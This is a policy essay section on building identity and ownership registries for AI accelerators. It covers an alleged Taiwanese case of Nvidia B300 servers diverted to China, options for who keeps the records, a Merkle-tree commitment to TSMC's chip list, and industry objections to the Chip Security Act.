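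The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that records where particular server processors are, already combines witnesses who visit the machine with radio beacons that reveal tampering, according to Sakurai, who considers the process costly. Its register covers processors, and there appears to be no published trial of tamper-evident packaging on AI accelerators.

Repairs would be the main difficulty. A seal over a server's whole GPU section would have to be broken whenever a technician replaced one of the eight modules. At the replacement rate estimated earlier for a fleet of 100,000, inspectors would have to reseal several servers a day. Sealing each module separately would leave the other seven seals intact, but each seal would have to withstand years of heat without blocking the cooling.

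## Who holds the authoritative record of chip identities

An inspector checks a seal, a key or a board serial number against a record, and the check is worthless if the record is false. The identity record lists the chips that manufacturers have made and each chip's identifiers. The ownership record uses ownership filings to list who holds each chip.

Nvidia could complete the identity part of a B200's entry on the day it tests the finished board, and would have to change it only after a repair or a key replacement. The ownership part changes at every sale and lease. Nvidia knows which key belongs to which chip, but not who bought one second-hand in Jakarta. A government can require the buyer to report the sale, but its officials can't tell from a 64-character fingerprint alone whether it belongs to a real chip.

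Cars and phones already have split records. A carmaker assigns each car a vehicle identification number, and American states record the owner. A phone maker gives each handset a 15-digit number, the IMEI, which starts with a code allocated through the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Network operators know which customer uses the handset. The weakness of both systems is that the number can be copied. A thief can put the number of a legally owned car on a stolen one of the same model, and the state's record will then lead the police to an innocent owner. A device key is much harder to copy, so a split record should work better for accelerators than for cars.

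### Who has which piece today

Several organisations each hold part of the two records, but much of the evidence for this is indirect.

| Holder | What it has | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, such as TSMC | The lot, wafer and position of each die | Inferred from industry practice |
| Accelerator's maker | The certificate for each device key, and probably a list of which key is on which board | Nvidia documents the certificates, but the list is inferred |
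| Board assembler | Which package is on which board | Inferred |
| Server builder | Which boards are in which chassis | Documented for builders that issue platform certificates, otherwise inferred |
| Governments | The exporter, recipient, product and quantity | Documented, but the standard filings do not identify individual chips |

The certificates have the best documentation. Nvidia runs the system that issues them, NVIDIA Device Identity Services. Nvidia certifies one key of a switch tray's security chip and the chip's manufacturer certifies another, according to Nvidia's *TPM Certificates*. But all five certificates in an H100's chain come from Nvidia, so if Nvidia's list of H100s were wrong, there would be no other company's certificate to check it against.

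A foundry's record can also name the wrong customer even when its data on the dies is accurate. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC presumably recorded each die's position on its wafer and listed a front company as the customer.

### The 130 servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan

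A Taiwanese criminal case shows what can happen when the companies that sell accelerators also check the buyers. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over the export to China of Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 accelerators. They included a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch. The fullest account, Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), is based on the prosecutors' statement. Its headline leaves out a ninth man, whom prosecutors charged in a related matter.

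The rules for selling these servers were strict on paper. A buyer had to be on a whitelist kept by Nvidia, document who would use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site.

Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, got onto the whitelist, but they have not disclosed how. It ordered 130 servers and said it would install them in a data centre run by Chief Telecom. The defendants allegedly knew that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for that many. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, and one of the Super Micro employees allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues to inspect a data centre and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space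 there. Chang then allegedly reported the inspection complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

The order went through Albatron Technology, a publicly listed distributor of Super Micro's products. Albatron's chief executive is also a defendant. Domino Theory's *Taiwan chip smuggling indictments raise questions about corporate compliance and legal loopholes*, citing the trade newspaper Digitimes, reports that using a listed distributor kept Super Micro from examining where the money came from.

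Flying Tiger dealt with the servers in three transactions, of 2, 64 and 64. The 66 servers in the first two all went to Chinese buyers. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the routes:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 |
| Total | 130 |

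Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to receive servers, and some allegedly built fake websites. Taiwanese customs intercepted the last 56 servers, whose papers listed Japan as the destination, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026). The head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 completed sales, or about $287,000 per server. The Next Web reported that a B300 server sells for around $1 million in China, nearly double the American price.

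Domino Theory points out that exporting advanced chips to China is a crime in the United States but not in Taiwan. Prosecutors instead charged eight of the nine with breach of trust and forgery. The ninth, a friend of one of the Super Micro managers, allegedly issued four false invoices that helped divert about NT$39 million from Albatron. Prosecutors want the maximum of five years in prison for four defendants, including Chang, whom they call the "key figure". No convictions have been reported yet. Nobody has accused Nvidia as a company of wrongdoing, and it says it will work with the authorities. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

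### What an identity record would have missed

Digitimes, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, wrote that "a compliance regime designed to track every unit was defeated from the inside". Better tracking would not have helped much at the point of sale, because the alleged lies were about where the servers would go and who would use them. All 130 servers were real. If each had the usual eight accelerators, an identity record would have listed 1,040 genuine B300s with the right keys and board serial numbers, and an ownership record would have correctly named Flying Tiger as the buyer.

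Asking several companies to confirm the sale would not have exposed those lies either. The defendants include people from Nvidia, Super Micro, the distributor, the data-centre company, the buyer, a customs broker and a trading firm. Any two of them could have signed a transfer entry.

The record would have become useful after delivery. If the buyer had been required to show signed replies from the Chief Telecom site by a deadline, it would have needed to have 1,040 chips there or find a way to relay the challenges. A customs officer who looked up the servers bound for Indonesia would have seen that they were registered to a site in Taiwan and that the buyer had agreed not to resell them. And if any of the 592 accelerators in the 74 smuggled servers came up for sale later, their keys would link them to Flying Tiger.

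An outsider could also have checked the claim about the data centre without inspecting any chips. Even at 10 kilowatts each, 130 servers need 1.3 megawatts. The local electricity company, which earns no commission on server sales, would know whether the site had that much spare power.

Nvidia responded by removing more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, according to The Next Web. This leaves fewer buyers to check, but the people who check them may still gain from the sale.

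### Four ways to keep the records

The accelerator's maker, a national agency such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or an international body could keep the records of both chip identities and owners. Alternatively, the maker could keep the identity records and the state the ownership records, with the key fingerprint linking the two.

| Test | Maker keeps both | National agency keeps both | International body keeps both | Maker and state keep one each |
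|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it complete? | Identities yes, but second-hand owners often missing | Yes, if the law covers every chip and transfer | Only for countries that take part | Yes, under the same laws as a national agency |
| Is the keeper independent? | No, it profits from sales | Of the maker, but not of its own government | Yes, if no member controls it | Each keeper can check the other |
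| Who could tamper from inside? | The maker's staff | The agency's staff | The body's staff | Staff at both, working together |
| Can other states use it? | If the maker agrees and its home country allows it | If the agency agrees | Yes, as a right of membership | If the state agrees, possibly through limited queries |
| Does it cover rival makers and chips never sold? | Only the maker's own chips | Those within its legal reach | Those of members | Those within the state's legal reach |

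Nvidia could start a record the soonest because it already certifies the keys. But the Taiwanese case is a strong argument against having Nvidia keep the ownership record too. If a distribution manager could report a false inspection as complete, a manager in the same job could probably have a sale marked as "checked". Giving the record to a department that earns nothing from sales would help, but the record would still cover only Nvidia's chips. An inspector with an unfamiliar key would have to ask each maker in turn. Small makers also go out of business, and their records could then be lost.

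BIS could put all makers in one register and has no sales targets, but the pending Chip Security Act would not give it all the powers it needs to keep that register. Huizenga's June text would let the Commerce Department demand information from manufacturers, but does not direct it to apply the bill's requirements to a company that only fabricates chips designed by others. It is therefore unclear whether BIS could use the law to get die lists from TSMC. The department could also waive requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. A waiver might leave a whole product line out of the record.

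Companies should be able to afford to collect the information. The Congressional Budget Office classifies the duty to supply it as a mandate on firms that don't need an export licence, and expects it to cost them less than $214 million a year in total, which is the legal threshold for a large mandate. The actual cost could be far lower.

Other governments may not trust an American register. Cankaya argues more generally that if a company under American or Chinese control made the chips, either country could find it hard to rely on the other's account of them. This matters most for a future treaty limiting AI development, under which China would want to know about American chips as much as the United States would want to know about Chinese ones.

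An international body could answer that concern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious model, although it does not hold the only records. Each country keeps accounts of its own nuclear material and reports them to the agency, whose inspectors check them. A chip agency would also need an arrangement with Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or the IAEA, but IAEA inspectors work there under a special agreement that includes the United States. A similar agreement for chips is possible, though it would probably take years to negotiate.

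Only an international body that includes China could expect to list the accelerators that Chinese factories make for Chinese companies, because an American agency would have no practical way to demand records of them. Chips that are never sold are easier to cover. Registering chips when they are made, rather than when they are first sold, would include the accelerators Google keeps for itself and list Google as their first owner.

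Splitting the records lets each keeper catch the other's mistakes. Suppose Nvidia's identity record lists 1,000,000 B200s, and the state's ownership record lists an outside owner for 940,000 of them. Nvidia says that 45,000 of the rest are in its own warehouses and 5,000 have been scrapped. That leaves 10,000 chips unaccounted for, which can be identified by their fingerprints. The comparison doesn't require Nvidia to reveal its wafer data or the state to tell Nvidia who owns second-hand chips.

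If an insider at Nvidia deleted 500 chips from the company's record, the state's record would still list their owners, with fingerprints that match nothing at Nvidia. Nvidia's record would likewise show 500 chips with no owner if an insider at the agency deleted the owners instead. Hiding the chips would require deleting the entries from both records, which is harder to arrange than bribing one person.

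This looks like the best place for the United States to start, since Nvidia already has the certificates and BIS already has authority over exporters. Other countries could set up ownership records in the same format. An international body could later keep an index with only a fingerprint and a country for each chip. If Malaysia and Poland both claimed the same fingerprint, the body would notice the conflict without knowing the owner's name in either country.

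### A public commitment to TSMC's list

If Nvidia never registered a chip and the buyer never filed, the chip could still be missing from both halves of a split record. The only remaining record of it might be at TSMC, which burns a number called an ECID into each die. Cankaya proposes protecting TSMC's ECID records by having the company publish a cryptographic commitment to them, a short value that fixes the records' contents without revealing them.

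Cankaya worries most about a dishonest employee. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, some of them current or former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's newest manufacturing process. Investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of TSMC screens. Someone with similar access who worked for smugglers might delete chips from a production database. Backups and access controls offer limited protection against an insider with a government's help, but the insider cannot alter the published value.

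The commitment would use a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. For four chips, TSMC would first hash each ECID, then hash the results in pairs:

```
h1 = hash(ECID 1)       h2 = hash(ECID 2)
h3 = hash(ECID 3)       h4 = hash(ECID 4)

h12 = hash(h1, h2)      h34 = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(h12, h34)
```

TSMC publishes only the root. If an employee later changes ECID 3, h3 changes, so h34 changes, and the root no longer matches the published one. Deleting the chip or adding a fifth would also change the root.

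Now suppose an inspector finds chip 3 in a data centre and wants to know whether it was on TSMC's list. TSMC gives the inspector two hashes, h4 and h12. The inspector reads the ECID from the chip and does three calculations:

1. Hash ECID 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 and compare the result with the published root.

If they match, chip 3 was on the list when TSMC published the root. The inspector has not seen the other three ECIDs.

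Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of chips the tree can hold, so *d* hashes are enough for 2^*d* chips. Since 2^23 is 8,388,608, a proof for one chip among eight million needs 23 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 736 bytes.

Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees. It has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, according to Cankaya, and the Chrome browser requires it. Anyone can read its entries, so a bank can look for false certificates in its own name. TSMC's entries, however, would stay private, and outsiders would have only the roots.

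Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a new root whenever it adds a batch of chips, but doesn't specify the batch size. Each new root should come with a proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one, as Certificate Transparency logs can provide. Without such a proof, an employee could drop old chips from the new tree and hope nobody checks them against the earlier root.

### Two problems with the commitment

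The simple version above can leak the ECID of a chip that isn't being inspected. ECIDs aren't random, so someone who knows the format can list every possible one. With 100,000 lot numbers, 25 wafers in a lot and 60 dies on a wafer, there are only 150 million. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches h4, which is the ECID of the chip next to chip 3 in the tree. TSMC can prevent this by hashing each ECID together with a different long random number, and revealing that number only for the chip under inspection. The length of a proof also reveals the rough size of the list, because 23 hashes suggest about 4 to 8 million chips. Adding dummy entries would hide the true number.

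The second problem is harder to fix, because the commitment reveals changes made after publication but can't show that the original list was complete. If TSMC left out 5,000 dies before computing the root, the root would still be valid for the shorter list.

Cankaya considers this threat somewhat contrived for chips that already exist, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is fairly convincing for a root covering past production, but weaker for future batches, because by then everyone would know that a chip missing from the tree is worth hiding.

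Inspectors could test for omissions by reading ECIDs from chips they find and asking TSMC for the proofs, but chips that someone deliberately left off the list are unlikely to be in data centres that inspectors visit. A better test is to compare the list with evidence that TSMC's record-keepers don't control, such as the number of blank wafers the company bought and the number of dies its customers paid for.

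The proposal would therefore be most useful for settling later disputes. Cankaya argues that TSMC should act soon because a root published before a dispute is more credible than one published during it. If TSMC has the records Cankaya expects, the proposal would require very little of it, and TSMC would not have to adopt a new identifier or show anyone its list. Nvidia could publish a similar commitment to its own table of ECIDs, key fingerprints and board serial numbers, which would also make that table harder to alter.

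### Objections on secrecy and trust

The main objections from industry groups and security lawyers have been to the Chip Security Act, mostly to its location checks. Some of these objections apply equally to a registry.

The most serious objection for a registry concerns other countries' trust. TechNet, a trade group for American technology companies, warns that foreign governments may see remote checks as giving the United States a continuing view into computer systems on their territory. That perception alone could lead them to restrict American hardware, even if nobody reads any user's data. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, makes a similar argument in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, predicting that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". The Semiconductor Industry Association's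 *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) also warns of damage to global trust in American chips.

These groups have a commercial interest in fewer rules, but their concern is plausible. A list of how many accelerators each Indian or French cloud company operates, and where, would be useful to American trade negotiators and spies, so buyers might reasonably doubt a promise that only export officers will read it.

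The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worries that hackers who found a flaw in the location system might learn where chips in sensitive military and government computers are. A central ownership record could leak the same information, though a thief would get only what the filings contain, not a live feed. The Center's other main point supports keeping an ownership record. It notes that location data alone cannot show whether a chip in Singapore is in a server that Google or Microsoft operates or in one that a Chinese shell company controls.

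Flynn also objects to a March version of the bill that raised the possibility of checking what work a chip is doing. The June amendment no longer lists such checks among the methods to study, although it lets the Commerce Department consider other ways to prevent unauthorised use. A registry does not need these checks, since a signed reply contains the chip's identity and firmware state but not its owner's data.

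Supporters have answered most of these points. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that data-centre operators already collect much more revealing data, such as each chip's power use, which can show when a company is training a model. The group says that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It suggests in-person audits for sites with no outside network connection. It also argues that tracking would increase exports, because without it the United States has to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is a risk.

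The replies about power data and audits are good, but the claim that data would stay with companies is too strong. The optional government record in Huizenga's text could include every covered chip, even those no one suspects of being diverted. A future secretary could turn it into the central list that foreign buyers fear.

The text requires the department to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms. The department must also explain in its proposed rules how they would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. Neither safeguard limits who may read the record or for what purpose, and a registry law should limit both.

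Both trade groups would rather spend money on enforcement. Flynn asks Congress for more staff at BIS, and TechNet wants more intelligence sharing and cooperation with allies. More inspectors would help, but they would still need a way to identify the chips they inspect.

### Answering a question without showing the list

Much of the conflict comes from imagining a file that officials can browse. Most people who use a registry need an answer about one chip, and the system could be built around that:

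| Who asks | Question | Answer | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of a used server | Does the seller own this chip? | Yes or no | Earlier owners |
| Customs officer | Does the record allow this chip to go to Japan? | Yes or no | The owner's other chips |
| Malaysian inspector | Does this chip belong at this site? | Yes or no | Chips at every other site |
| Export investigator with a warrant | Who last signed for this chip? | A name and a date | Everyone else's entries |

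A registry could also use a Merkle tree, hashing each field of an entry separately with its own random number and combining the hashes into one for the whole entry. A cloud company could then show an inspector the site and licence number and prove that both belong to the registered entry, without revealing the leasing firm's name.

An official could still try to rebuild the whole list by asking the registry about every chip. Fingerprints make this difficult because nobody can guess a 256-bit number, but officials might obtain a list of fingerprints. The registry could therefore require a fresh signed reply from the chip with each query, so that only someone with access to the chip could ask about it. It could also log every query and let an outside auditor read the log.

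Customs officers would need an exception, since the servers they handle are boxed and powered off. They would have to look up servers by board or chassis serial number, which is much easier to guess. The registry could limit each officer's account to shipments that an exporter has declared at the officer's port, and send a warning if someone there started looking up serial numbers in order.
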